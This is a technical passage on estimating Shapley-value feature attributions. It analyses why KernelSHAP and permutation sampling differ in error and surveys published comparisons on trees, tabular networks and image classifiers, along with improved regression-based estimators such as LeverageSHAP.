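Let r(S) be the residual of a coalition when the coefficients are the exact Shapley values:

$$r(S) = v(S) - v(\text{none}) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

The residual, v minus the linear fit, is zero for the empty and the full coalition. In the toy game v = 2z₁ + z₂ + 6z₁z₂z₃, it is −2 for every single feature and −4 for every pair, yet the regression over all of these six coalitions returns the exact Shapley values.

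It does so because the residuals have the same total for each feature. The three coalitions that contain feature 1 have residuals of −2, −4 and −4, which add up to −10, and the totals for features 2 and 3 are also −10. Because the coefficients have a fixed sum, the fit could improve only by moving attribution from one feature to another, and this doesn't help when the totals are equal. In larger games, the totals are equal once each residual is multiplied by its kernel weight. The additive fit therefore causes no error when the regression uses every coalition, no matter how poorly the fit matches v.

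Fitting KernelSHAP to only a sample of the coalitions can distort the attributions. Suppose the sample contains only {1, 2} and {1, 3}, with v({1, 2}) = 3 and v({1, 3}) = 2. The coefficients must satisfy β₁ + β₂ = 3 and β₁ + β₃ = 2 and sum to 9, so β₁ = −4, β₂ = 7 and β₃ = 6. Feature 1 has the largest Shapley value but gets a negative attribution. Both sampled coalitions include feature 1, and both have values 4 below the sum of their members' Shapley values, so the regression lowers feature 1's coefficient.

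The same reasoning works for any sample. For a fixed set of coalitions, the regression's answer is linear in v, so fitting v is the same as fitting its additive part and its residuals separately and adding the results. The additive part comes back exactly if there are enough independent coalitions. The error is therefore what the regression returns when it is applied to the residuals alone, with coefficients that sum to zero:

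$$\hat\beta - \phi = \arg\min_{\sum_i e_i = 0}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Bigl(r(S_k) - \sum_{i \in S_k} e_i\Bigr)^2$$

The residuals for {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both −4. The solution is e = (−8, 4, 4), the difference between (−4, 7, 6) and the Shapley values.

To see how the error shrinks, let wₖ be a vector with the entry 1 − sₖ/d for each feature in Sₖ and −sₖ/d for every other feature, where sₖ is the size of Sₖ. Then

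$$\hat\beta - \phi = \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_k w_k^{\top}\Bigr)^{+} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_k\, r(S_k)$$

where ⁺ means the inverse on vectors whose entries sum to zero. The average on the right has an expected value of zero, because the residuals balance, so its typical size falls as 1/√n. It is also proportional to the residuals. The inverse matrix depends only on which coalitions were drawn and not on the network. It settles down as n grows, but when there are barely enough coalitions it can be very large and turn small residuals into large errors.

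### What the sample bound says

The bound of Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, m = O(γ/(δε²) + d log d · log(d/δ)), has one term for each of these factors. The quantity γ measures the part of the game that no additive game can fit. For the distribution from which KernelSHAP draws its coalitions, their definition works out to

$$\gamma = 2H \sum_{s=1}^{d-1} R_s, \qquad H = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$$

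where Rₛ is the average squared residual over all coalitions of size s. In the toy game, H is 1.5, R₁ is 4 and R₂ is 16, so γ is 60. This agrees with the expected summed squared error of 60/n that KernelSHAP approaches in that game. In general, the error approaches γ/n as n grows.

The other term, which is the same for any network, ensures that the inverse matrix is well behaved. Its main factor, d log d, is about 5,200 for 784 pixels. Including the remaining logarithm and the constants from the proof, the term requires roughly 300,000 coalitions for a failure probability of 5%, or nearly 400 per pixel.

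The 300,000 coalitions that the bound requires are certainly enough to control the matrix, but far fewer may be enough. For example, an additive game has γ = 0, and 783 independent coalitions give the exact answer, but the bound still requires 300,000. The textbook regression formula from the previous section gives an extra error of only about 10% with ten evaluations per pixel, so a shortage of coalitions should matter mainly at smaller budgets.

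### Sampled orders have the same source of error

When a feature joins a coalition, the additive part of the game changes by exactly φᵢ. The marginal contribution is therefore φᵢ plus the change in the residual, and the error of one order is simply the list of these changes. Let Dₛ be the mean squared change in the residual when the s-th feature joins, averaged over all orders. The expected summed squared error of one order is then

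$$\sum_{s=1}^{d} D_s$$

In the toy game, the residual goes from 0 to −2, then to −4, then back to 0, whatever the order. The squared changes are 4, 4 and 16, which add up to 24, the error calculated earlier. Shapley sampling is also exact for additive games, and all of its error comes from the residuals.

Suppose we multiply every residual by some number λ and leave the additive part alone. The Shapley values stay the same, because the residuals form a game whose Shapley values are all zero. For any given coalitions and orders, the errors of KernelSHAP and of sampling are both multiplied by λ, so making a game less additive in this way cannot change which method is better. The ranking must depend on the pattern of the residuals, the number of features or the choice of coalitions.

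To compare the methods at equal cost, let N be the number of evaluations besides those of the baseline and the full input. This pays for N coalitions or N/(d − 1) orders. When N is large, the expected summed squared errors are

$$\text{KernelSHAP: } \frac{2H}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{d-1} R_s \qquad\qquad \text{sampling: } \frac{d-1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{d} D_s$$

KernelSHAP's error depends on how large the residuals of the linear fit are, while Shapley sampling's error depends on how much those residuals change from one coalition to the next. For the toy game, the formulas give 60/N for KernelSHAP and 48/N for Shapley sampling, so KernelSHAP needs 25% more evaluations for the same accuracy.

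### The three-feature game at small budgets

With only four evaluations, we can list every possible outcome. One order uses two intermediate coalitions, and there are 15 ways to choose two different coalitions for the regression:

- Three choices are complementary pairs, such as {1} and {2, 3}, which do not determine all the coefficients.
- Six choices are nested, such as {1} and {1, 3}. The regression then matches the estimate from a single order, whose summed squared error is 24.
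- Three choices consist of two single features, and their error is also 24.
- Three choices consist of two pairs of features, such as {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and their error is 96.

The average is 42 without the three unsolvable choices. The table extends the calculation to larger budgets. The regression always uses distinct coalitions, and each set of them is equally likely. A dash means that the method cannot use exactly that budget or has no unique solution.

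| Network evaluations | Independent orders | Regression | Order and its reverse | Regression on complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 42 | – | – |
| 5 | – | 21.6 | – | – |
| 6 | 12 | 9.46 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | – | 3.75 | – | – |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The regression starts with a larger error than Shapley sampling because some sets of coalitions give very poor estimates, but its error is smaller by the sixth evaluation. Much of this improvement comes from never repeating a coalition. Eight evaluations cover every coalition in the game, whereas three independent orders in Shapley sampling can repeat coalitions. An image has too many coalitions for any sample to cover a noticeable share of them, so the regression's error does not fall to zero there as it does in this game.

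Pairing changes which method has the lower error, and this change persists in large samples. If we draw complementary pairs independently, the toy game's error approaches 12/N for KernelSHAP and 24/N for Shapley sampling with each order paired with its reverse. Without pairing, KernelSHAP's error on the same game, with the same residuals, is slightly higher than that of Shapley sampling.

Rundel and colleagues note that every game is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign between a coalition and its complement, and an even part, which does not. The Shapley values of the even part are all zero. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) proves that paired sampling separates the two parts in the regression, so the even part no longer adds noise. In the toy game, the residual is −2 for a single feature and −4 for its complement. The even part of both is −3, and removing it leaves odd parts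 of 1 and −1.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) shows that paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the same estimates as a regression that also includes every two-feature interaction, for any game, including those with higher-order interactions. A program that pairs its coalitions therefore makes, in effect, a much weaker "linearity assumption" than one that doesn't.

### Smooth games favor sampling

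Suppose a network's output is the square of the share of pixels present, v(S) = (s/d)², where s is the number of pixels in coalition S and d is the total number of pixels. Each pixel has a Shapley value of 1/d, so the linear fit is s/d and the residual is (s/d)² − s/d. The residual reaches −0.25 when half the pixels are present, but adding one pixel never changes it by more than 1/d. Shapley sampling subtracts the values of v for two coalitions that differ by one pixel, so nearly all of the residual cancels. KernelSHAP doesn't take these differences, so it can only average the residuals out over many coalitions.

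The formulas above show how much this matters for independent, unpaired draws:

| Features | KernelSHAP's error × N | Sampling's error × N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4.1 | 0.31 | 13 |
| 784 | 378 | 0.33 | about 1,100 |

With 784 pixels, KernelSHAP would need about 1,100 times as many evaluations as sampling to reach the same error. Every row uses the same function with a different number of features. The middle and bottom rows have as many features as the Parkinson's and MNIST networks in the 2019 experiment.

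Pairing would remove the difference here, because both paired methods are exact for a game with no interactions beyond order two. But if there are 784 pixels and the output is the cube of the share present, paired KernelSHAP needs about 270 times as many evaluations as paired orders.

The ranking reverses for a very irregular game. One example is an additive game with an independent random number, with mean zero and the same variance, added to the value of every intermediate coalition. Neighboring coalitions then have unrelated residuals, so subtracting them doubles the variance instead of canceling it. With 784 pixels, sampling needs about 108 times as many evaluations as KernelSHAP. By most standards this game is more complex than the smooth one, since it has interactions of every order. We therefore cannot predict from complexity alone which estimator will do better.

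A trained image classifier is probably closer to the smooth case. Switching one pixel of a digit usually changes the score only slightly, while the score of an image with half its pixels missing can be far from the value an additive game would give. Both effects would favor sampling, but Ancona and colleagues did not measure either one on their networks.

### Errors that spread to other features

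The two methods also distribute their error differently across features, which the summed error does not show. Suppose the features fall into groups, and each feature interacts only with others in its group. When a feature is added, only its own group's part of the residual can change, and over a complete order the changes within each group add up to zero. One order therefore gives the correct total for every group, and only the division within a group can be wrong. Mayer and Wüthrich call this additive recovery and prove that it holds for sampled orders, with or without pairing. KernelSHAP lacks this property, even with pairing.

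They demonstrate it on a game with five features. The first two interact only with each other, and the other three form a separate group with a higher-order interaction. A single order and its reverse gave the exact values for the first two features, −0.8153 and −0.1830. Paired KernelSHAP with 100 random draws gave −0.8593 for the first feature. A five-feature game has only 15 complementary pairs of intermediate coalitions, so 100 draws will usually include them all, but some pairs appear more often than their kernel weights specify, which is enough to unbalance the residuals.

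Sampling still made large errors in the second group. It gave feature 4 a value of 1.4810 instead of 0.5998, and its errors on features 3 and 5 offset this exactly. Additive recovery keeps the error among the features whose interactions caused it, but doesn't make the total error small.

In another example, with nine features in three groups, one feature order and its reverse gave the correct group totals of 0.3981, 3.5639 and −0.7954. KernelSHAP gave −0.9400 for the last total. Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using the property to find such groups, because the sampled errors of features in different groups are uncorrelated. With a finite number of orders, the measured correlations are not exactly zero, so the user must decide which are small enough to ignore.

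A null player, a feature that never changes v, is a group of one with a total of zero. If we add one to the toy game as feature 4, Shapley sampling gives it zero in every order. But if KernelSHAP's regression uses the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, where v is 3, 2 and 2, the coefficients are −1, 4, 3 and 3. Feature 4 gets the same attribution as feature 3, whose true value is 2, because the regression assigns it some of the interaction among the other three features.

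The same should happen with the black pixels of an MNIST digit if the software leaves them in the regression. Mayer and Wüthrich did not test images, so this is an inference from the mechanism.

To estimate the size of this effect in the smooth game, suppose 150 of the 784 pixels are not black and the output is the square of the share of those 150 that are present. With all 784 pixels in both methods and no pairing, KernelSHAP's expected squared error is about 217 times that of sampling. If only KernelSHAP drops the black pixels, the ratio falls to 32. If both methods drop them, the ratio is 169, because sampling's error also falls when it stops spending most of its evaluations on pixels that don't affect the output. In games like this, the black pixels add a lot of error to KernelSHAP but are not the main reason its error is larger than sampling's.

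### How well linearity explains the 2019 result

Ancona and colleagues' explanation is partly right. KernelSHAP's sampling error arises entirely because an additive game does not match v exactly, and on an input with hundreds of pixels this mismatch can make its error much larger than that of Shapley sampling. The formulas predict a large gap if the network's residuals change smoothly as pixels are added, especially if the version of KernelSHAP that Ancona and colleagues used did not pair its coalitions.

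Non-additivity is also the only source of error in Shapley sampling, so it doesn't by itself explain why KernelSHAP's error is larger. The same residuals probably harm the regression more because sampling subtracts the values of neighboring coalitions, which cancels most of the residuals. This advantage depends on the game being smooth, and it can disappear or reverse when the game is irregular.

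The evidence that the problem grows with model complexity is much weaker. Scaling up the residuals leaves the ranking unchanged, and KernelSHAP does better than Shapley sampling in a game with completely irregular interactions. The number of features is a more likely explanation. In the smooth game, increasing only the number of features from 18, as in the Parkinson's data, to 784, as in MNIST, raises the ratio from 13 to about 1,100. Someone comparing only those two cases could easily mistake the effect of more features for the effect of a more complex network.

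Too few coalitions could also have produced part of the gap, as could an unusual implementation. An experiment on one trained network could separate these causes:

1. Replace the network with the additive game built from its reference Shapley values. KernelSHAP should now be exact once it has enough independent coalitions. Any error beyond rounding would point to the implementation, for example a penalty that was left on or weights that are too small to enforce the constraint.
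2. Go back to the real network and run both estimators at budgets from two to several hundred evaluations per pixel. A gap caused by too few coalitions should mostly close by about ten per pixel. A gap caused by the pattern of the residuals should settle at a constant ratio of squared errors.
3. Compute the residuals along a few dozen random orders. The first s features of a random order are a random coalition of size s, so the same evaluations give estimates of both Rₛ and Dₛ. Put these into the two error formulas and compare the predicted ratio with the one measured at large budgets. If they agree, non-additivity accounts for the gap.
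4. Repeat the comparison with pairing and without the black pixels, changing one of these at a time.

The third step needs a very accurate reference, because r(S) contains the sum of up to 783 Shapley values and so also the sum of their errors. Testing the claim about complexity would take two more comparisons. One would train networks of different depths on the same images, with the same number of pixels. The other would use a single network and merge the pixels into larger and larger tiles, which changes the number of features without changing the model.

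## Measured comparisons on other models

Ancona and colleagues found that sampling beat KernelSHAP on LeNet-5, but Lundberg and Lee had reported the opposite for decision trees when they introduced KernelSHAP. Some later comparisons favor sampling, and others favor KernelSHAP. Most use either fewer than 20 features, so that full enumeration can supply the reference, or tree models, for which exact algorithms exist.

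### The decision trees of 2016 and 2017

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, tested both estimators on two decision trees and explained one input for each. One tree used all of its 10 features, and the other used only 3 of 100. Lundberg and Lee ran each estimator 200 times at each number of evaluations tested and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles of its estimates for three features.

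The regression was much more accurate on both trees. Lundberg and Lee say that sampled orders are effective for small or nearly linear models, and that regression does much better on non-linear ones. Ancona and colleagues later speculated that sampled orders do better on complex models. Neither the 2016 tests nor the 2019 experiment varied non-linearity alone. The 2016 plots do not include a nearly linear model, and the two estimators would not differ on a purely additive one.

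In 2017, Lundberg and Lee used the same two kinds of tree as evidence that KernelSHAP needs fewer evaluations than sampling, and said the gain is largest when the regression has a penalty. The plots in both papers show only the penalized version, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

For the sparse tree, the penalty could account for all of it. Suppose we add 97 null players to the toy game v = 2z₁ + z₂ + 6z₁z₂z₃, so that only 3 of 100 features matter. Each feature order now takes 99 evaluations, but at most three of them change v. KernelSHAP wastes evaluations too. In about 71% of its draws, the three relevant features are all present or all absent, which doesn't help divide the total of 9 among them. With N evaluations besides the baseline and the full input, and without pairing, the expected summed squared errors for large N are:

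| Estimator | Error × N |
|---|---|
| Whole feature orders | 2,376 |
| Each feature sampled separately | 4,800 |
| KernelSHAP on all 100 features | 5,229 |
| KernelSHAP on the three relevant features | 207 |

Without a penalty, KernelSHAP needs 2.2 times as many evaluations as sampling whole orders. If the lasso always selects exactly the three relevant features, KernelSHAP needs less than a tenth as many. That is the best case for the penalty, but a tree with 97 unused features comes close to it.

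The second row of the table matters because Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe the sampling method as estimating each feature's attribution separately. If they used this version in their tests, part of the gap comes from the choice of sampler.

The dense tree is better evidence for the regression itself because it has no unused features for a penalty to remove. But it is a favorable case for regression, since 10 features give only 1,022 intermediate coalitions, and a regression that never repeats one becomes exact after 1,024 evaluations. A single tree's output also jumps when a feature switches it to another branch, and irregular games favor regression.

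The tree results are therefore compatible with the LeNet-5 result. Ancona and colleagues used no penalty, and their network had 784 inputs.

### Exponential games with four and ten features

Mayer and Wüthrich compared the paired versions of both methods on the four-feature game v = exp(β·z) − 1. They summed the per-sample variances in each method's covariance matrix and got 0.00151 for KernelSHAP and 0.00165 for Shapley sampling. A sample is a pair of coalitions in KernelSHAP and a pair of orders in Shapley sampling. They judged the two methods roughly equal.

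The two sums cover different features. KernelSHAP's matrix leaves out the fourth feature, because its value follows from the other three, while the matrix for sampling includes all four. Calculating the variances of all four features directly from the game gives 0.00218 for KernelSHAP and 0.00158 for sampling, so sampling is better per sample.

KernelSHAP uses two evaluations for each pair of coalitions, and Shapley sampling uses six for each additional pair of orders. With the same number of evaluations, KernelSHAP's summed variance is a little less than half that of Shapley sampling.

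The same reversal is stronger in the ten-feature game. Mayer and Wüthrich drew the ten components of β once from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed. At equal numbers of samples, Shapley sampling had a clearly smaller standard deviation for the first feature, and its covariance matrices had smaller eigenvalues. Mayer and Wüthrich then multiplied the eigenvalues by the number of evaluations per sample, which they counted as 2 for KernelSHAP and 20 for Shapley sampling. The adjusted eigenvalues were smaller for KernelSHAP.

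Two corrections would help sampling slightly. One is to reuse the values for the baseline and the full input, which reduces the evaluations it needs from 20 to 18. The other is to account for the feature that KernelSHAP's matrix again omits. Each correction should make a difference of roughly a tenth, unless the omitted feature is especially noisy, so they would change which method does better only if the adjusted gap were small.

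Neither estimator is necessary for this game. Mayer and Wüthrich used sample sizes of at least 256, and 256 pairs of orders take 4,610 evaluations, more than four times as many as computing the exact values.

### Neural networks and random forests on tabular data

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, compared Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP with a new estimator on eight datasets. They used the SHAP library's implementations and gave each method 40 evaluations per feature, which is enough for about 20 pairs of feature orders in Shapley sampling. Each game used a single baseline input.

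For datasets with fewer than 30 features, they explained a neural network and computed its exact Shapley values by enumeration. For larger datasets they explained a random forest, whose Shapley values can be computed with an exact algorithm. Fumagalli and colleagues use datasets with the same names in their benchmark. They list 12 to 15 features for the first four in the table below and 30, 60, 79 and 101 for the others, so the first four models should be neural networks.

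The errors are NMSE values, summarized over at least 10 runs. The last two columns give the error of sampling divided by that of KernelSHAP, so a number above 1 means KernelSHAP was more accurate.

| Dataset | Model | KernelSHAP, mean | Sampling, mean | Ratio of means | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | network | 1.57 × 10⁻³ | 4.26 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Forest fires | network | 6.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 | 2.0 |
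| Real estate | network | 2.30 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.04 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Bike sharing | network | 2.81 × 10⁻³ | 5.87 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer | forest | 2.30 × 10⁻³ | 1.07 × 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Independent (synthetic) | forest | 1.50 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| NHANES (health survey) | forest | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Communities and crime | forest | 9.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 0.5 |

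KernelSHAP has the lower mean error on six of the eight datasets. On one of the other two, the real estate data, the difference doesn't matter in practice because both methods are accurate to within about 0.02%. KernelSHAP has the lower median error on five datasets, including all four with neural networks.

If the error follows the 1/m rule, the error ratios also give the ratios of evaluations needed, so sampling would need two to three and a half times as many evaluations to match KernelSHAP's mean error on the Adult, forest fire and bike sharing data. All of these errors are fairly small. On the Adult data, the relative error is about 4% for KernelSHAP and 6.5% for sampling.

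The results on these networks are evidence against a general rule that KernelSHAP does worse than sampling on neural networks, but it may still do worse on networks with hundreds of inputs. With 14 features, 560 evaluations cover about 3% of all coalitions if none are repeated. No feasible number of evaluations could cover that share for an image with 784 varying pixels.

For the random forests, KernelSHAP has the lower mean error on three of the four datasets, but sampling has the lower median error on three. On the NHANES data, sampling's median error is a third of KernelSHAP's, but its mean error is twice KernelSHAP's. A typical run of sampling was more accurate there, and a few poor runs raised the mean. A few poor runs also raised sampling's mean error on the communities data, where it exceeds the third quartile of sampling's errors.

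Someone who explains a single prediction gets only one run, so the occasional bad run matters. But with as few as 10 runs per dataset, one or two runs can determine which method has the lower mean. Sampling is clearly better by both summaries only on the breast cancer data.

The median ratios are more favorable to sampling on the large datasets than on the small ones, as expected if having more features hurts KernelSHAP. But the model also changes from a network on the small datasets to a forest on the large ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of the model.

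The shift is also smaller than a smooth game would produce. If the output is the cube of the share of features present, paired KernelSHAP needs about 6 times as many evaluations as sampling paired orders for 30 features, and about 25 times as many for 101. KernelSHAP's measured median error is 4.6 times that of sampling on the breast cancer data and 2.1 times on the communities data. A forest averages many step functions, so its residuals probably change less smoothly than those in the cubic game.

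The KernelSHAP figures also depend on the library's penalty setting, which is not stated in the main text. On the communities data, which has 101 features, the errors correspond to a relative error of about 1%. It is therefore unlikely that the default limit of ten features was used, unless those ten carry nearly all of the attribution.

### Image and text classifiers with up to 16 features

The benchmark of Fumagalli and colleagues includes five games built on larger neural networks. To keep exact Shapley values within reach, they did not use single pixels as features. Instead, they divided images into patches or irregular regions called superpixels, and they cut text down to short excerpts:

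| Network | Input | Features | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | ImageNet photographs in 3 × 3 patches | 9 | 512 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet photographs in superpixels | 14 | 16,384 |
| DistilBERT, a language model | excerpts of film reviews | 14 | 16,384 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet photographs in 4 × 4 patches | 16 | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 images | 16 | 65,536 |

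The experiments covered 30 inputs for each game, with budgets from d + 1 evaluations up to 20,000 or the total number of coalitions, whichever was smaller. The methods included sampled orders and KernelSHAP. The results are plotted as curves, and the text compares each of these two methods with the paper's new estimator, but not with each other. The paper reports that all methods needed more evaluations on the image and text games than on the small tabular ones to identify the five most important features equally well.

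Even a clear ranking in these curves would not apply directly to standard KernelSHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues drew every coalition size equally often, whereas the Shapley kernel favors very small and very large coalitions. They also sampled without repeats, so for the network with nine patches, 512 evaluations make the regression exact but are enough for only 63 sampled orders, which still leave an error. The regression must therefore have the lower error at the right end of the plot, however the two methods compare with fewer evaluations.

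The ResNet18, DistilBERT and ImageNet transformer games come from a public collection. *shapiq* (2024) describes 11 benchmark games with exact values for 2,042 configurations in total. Because the games are precomputed, testing the two standard methods on them would take little compute. The test would address a different question from the 2019 experiment, because these networks are far more complex than LeNet-5 but their games have far fewer features. If KernelSHAP did well, that would be evidence against the idea that complexity alone is the problem.

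### Tree models on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Grouping pixels makes the games small, but some experiments have kept every pixel as a separate feature. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee ran KernelSHAP on a convolutional network for MNIST with 50,000 samples, or about 64 per pixel. To compare it with DeepLIFT and LIME, they masked the pixels that each method picked out and measured how far the network's output moved from one digit toward another. This experiment did not include Shapley sampling or measure error in the Shapley values.

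Chen, Seshadri and colleagues used their boosted trees for MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test several versions of the regression. They explained 10 test images from each dataset, using the first image in the training set as the baseline. They scored each method by NMSE, by the rank correlation with the exact values, and by how quickly the model's output changed when they inserted or deleted the 100 highest-ranked pixels.

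After 100,000 samples on MNIST, all methods had similar insertion and deletion scores, but the SHAP library's KernelSHAP had a very high rank correlation. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues suggest that the library benefits from starting with the smallest and largest coalitions, all of which it can evaluate within this budget before it draws any at random.

Another reason may be that the library sets the values of null players to exactly zero. If another estimator gave small random values to the pixels that are black in both images, its rank correlation would worsen much more than its NMSE. This would fit the other results on images, where the paper's own regression had a lower NMSE than the library's version.

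The result shows that a linear fit can rank hundreds of pixels accurately with about 128 evaluations per pixel. The main experiments did not include sampled orders, so they do not establish that KernelSHAP needs fewer evaluations than sampling. The same 100,000 evaluations would have been enough for 127 orders on MNIST and 32 on CIFAR-10.

It is also unclear how far the tree result applies to a convolutional network, whose interactions can involve more than ten pixels and whose output probably changes more smoothly than the trees' output does. A high rank correlation on trees is therefore weak evidence against the LeNet-5 result.

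On smaller tabular datasets with up to 101 features, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that the library's KernelSHAP was generally less accurate than their own regression estimators but more accurate than estimators that, like unbiased KernelSHAP, replace the regression with a direct average. They turned off the library's penalty for these tests. Regression programs thus differ measurably in accuracy, so a comparison with sampling can depend on which one someone uses.

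### Results by model, number of features and budget

The table below includes the three networks from 2019. Where a source gives the number of evaluations per sample, the winner is the method with the lower error at an equal number of evaluations. A dash in the last column means the source does not rank the two standard methods in its text or does not test both.

| Model | Features | Evaluations | More accurate method |
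|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential game | 4 | large-sample limit | KernelSHAP |
| Exponential game | 10 | large-sample limit | KernelSHAP |
| Single decision tree | 10 | range of budgets | KernelSHAP with a penalty |
| Single decision tree using 3 features | 100 | range of budgets | KernelSHAP with a penalty |
| Neural networks, tabular data | under 30 | 40 per feature | KernelSHAP on three datasets, no practical difference on one |
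| Neural network, Parkinson's data | 18 | 1 to 1,000 per feature | – |
| Vision transformers, ResNet18, DistilBERT | 9 to 16 | up to 20,000 | – |
| Random forest, breast cancer | 30 | 40 per feature | sampling |
| Random forest, synthetic data | 60 | 40 per feature | KernelSHAP |
| Random forests, NHANES and communities | 79 and 101 | 40 per feature | KernelSHAP by the mean, sampling by the median |
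| Neural network, DNA sequences | 200 | 1 to 1,000 per feature | – |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 784 | 1 to 1,000 per feature | sampling |
| Boosted trees, MNIST | 784 | 100,000 | – |
| Boosted trees, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 100,000 | – |

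## Estimators that need fewer evaluations

KernelSHAP's sampling error depends on which coalitions it draws, how the regression weights them, and how closely the fitted additive game matches v. Researchers have tried to improve all three, mostly by building on the regression rather than on Shapley sampling.

### Drawing coalitions by leverage score

A leverage score measures how strongly a regression's fitted value for one row depends on that row's own observation. If xᵢ is the i-th row of the regression's matrix X, its score is

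$$\ell_i = x_i\,(X^{\top}X)^{+}\,x_i^{\top}$$

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, draw coalitions with probability proportional to this score and call the method LeverageSHAP. Computing the scores directly would take a matrix with 2ᵈ − 2 rows, one for each intermediate coalition. Musco and Witter avoid this by proving that the score depends only on the coalition's size s:

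$$\ell(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}}$$

The formula comes from cancelling the factor s(d − s). With the constraint built in, a coalition's row is the vector w from the analysis of the residuals, multiplied by the square root of the kernel weight. The squared length of w is s(d − s)/d, and the kernel weight has s(d − s) in its denominator, so the squared length of the row depends on s only through the binomial coefficient.

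The scores of all coalitions of one size sum to 1, so LeverageSHAP draws every size from 1 to d − 1 equally often. For 784 pixels, half of the coalitions it draws contain between 196 and 588 pixels, compared with 15% for KernelSHAP. Only 0.3% contain one pixel or all but one, compared with 14% for KernelSHAP. In the regression, LeverageSHAP weights each sampled coalition by 1/(s(d − s)), so the estimates still converge to the Shapley values.

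These weights also give every draw the same influence on the fit. KernelSHAP weights its draws equally, but w is 14 times as long for a coalition of half the image's pixels as for a single pixel. The few half-size coalitions in its sample therefore affect the coefficients far more than the others.

Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted coefficients bring the full regression's weighted sum of squared residuals to within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum if the expected budget is

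$$m = O\!\left(d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)$$

The squared error of the attributions is then at most εκ times the sum of the squared Shapley values, where κ is the part of v that the additive game does not fit, divided by the part that differences among the Shapley values explain. κ is zero when v is additive and undefined when all Shapley values are equal.

The first term is the number of coalitions that the proof by Chen, Seshadri and colleagues requires for a stable regression. For 784 pixels, this term is roughly 300,000 in the KernelSHAP bound and about 80,000 in the LeverageSHAP bound.

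Musco and Witter compared LeverageSHAP with the SHAP library's KernelSHAP on boosted trees for eight tabular datasets. LeverageSHAP's squared error was about half as large on average. At ten evaluations per feature, KernelSHAP's mean error was 2.5 times LeverageSHAP's on the Adult census data, 1.7 times on the communities data and 1.4 times on NHANES. By the 1/m rule, KernelSHAP would need more evaluations by the same factors to match LeverageSHAP. Both methods pair their coalitions, so pairing does not explain the difference.

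### The best sizes depend on the residuals

Whether middle-sized coalitions are worth drawing depends on where the additive game fits badly. Suppose an estimator draws size s with probability pₛ and weights its draws accordingly. For large N, the γ of Chen, Seshadri and colleagues gives an expected summed squared error of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{d-1} \frac{d}{s(d-s)}\,\frac{R_s}{p_s}$$

where Rₛ is again the average squared residual at size s. Besides the two existing distributions, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues propose an intermediate one, the geometric mean of the kernel weights and the leverage scores. It draws size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)).

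For 784 pixels and unpaired draws, the formula gives these values of error × N:

| Residuals of the additive game | KernelSHAP | Intermediate | LeverageSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 for single pixels, 0 elsewhere | 14.5 | 85 | 784 |
| R = 1 for half the image, 0 elsewhere | 14.5 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| R = 1 at every size | 11,300 | 7,200 | 11,300 |
| Smooth game, v = (s/d)² | 378 | 175 | 131 |

LeverageSHAP improves on KernelSHAP by at most a factor of 3.6 here, when all the residuals are at subsets containing half the image. If they are all at single pixels, its error is 54 times as large as KernelSHAP's. The intermediate distribution avoids most of that loss, and it is the best way to sample subset sizes when the residuals are equally large at every size.

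Chen, Seshadri and colleagues built an artificial model on which leverage scores do clearly worse than the kernel weights and the intermediate distribution. On their boosted trees, leverage scores did slightly better than the intermediate distribution and clearly better than the kernel weights. They did not determine whether the kernel weights or the intermediate distribution would help on neural networks. Measuring Rₛ along random orders would show this for a given network.

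In the smooth game, most of the gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling, whose error × N is 0.33, remains even with a better choice of coalition sizes. Most of the gap also remains with pairing when the output is the cube of the share of pixels present. In that case, LeverageSHAP halves KernelSHAP's error but still needs about 130 times as many evaluations as paired orders.

### Repeated coalitions and random weights

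Independent draws can repeat a coalition. If the program stores v, a repeat needs no new network evaluation, but it also adds no new value of v. Sampling without replacement avoids repeats. LeverageSHAP uses a separate random draw to include or exclude each complementary pair, and divides the kernel weight of each included pair by its probability of inclusion. To avoid going through every pair, the program first draws how many coalitions of each size to include, then picks that many at random.

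In Musco and Witter's tests, sampling without replacement cut LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of 1.1 to 10 on datasets with few features, with the largest gains as the budget approached the number of coalitions. It had little effect on datasets with many features, where repeats are rare. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that, for the regression, sampling with replacement was slightly better on some datasets. Their tests also used boosted trees and paired coalitions.

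If a program draws with replacement and stores the values, each distinct coalition usually gets a weight equal to the number of times it came up. That number is partly luck. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replace it with its expected value, given that the coalition came up at least once. If each of L draws selects coalition S with probability p, this is

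$$\frac{Lp}{1-(1-p)^L}$$

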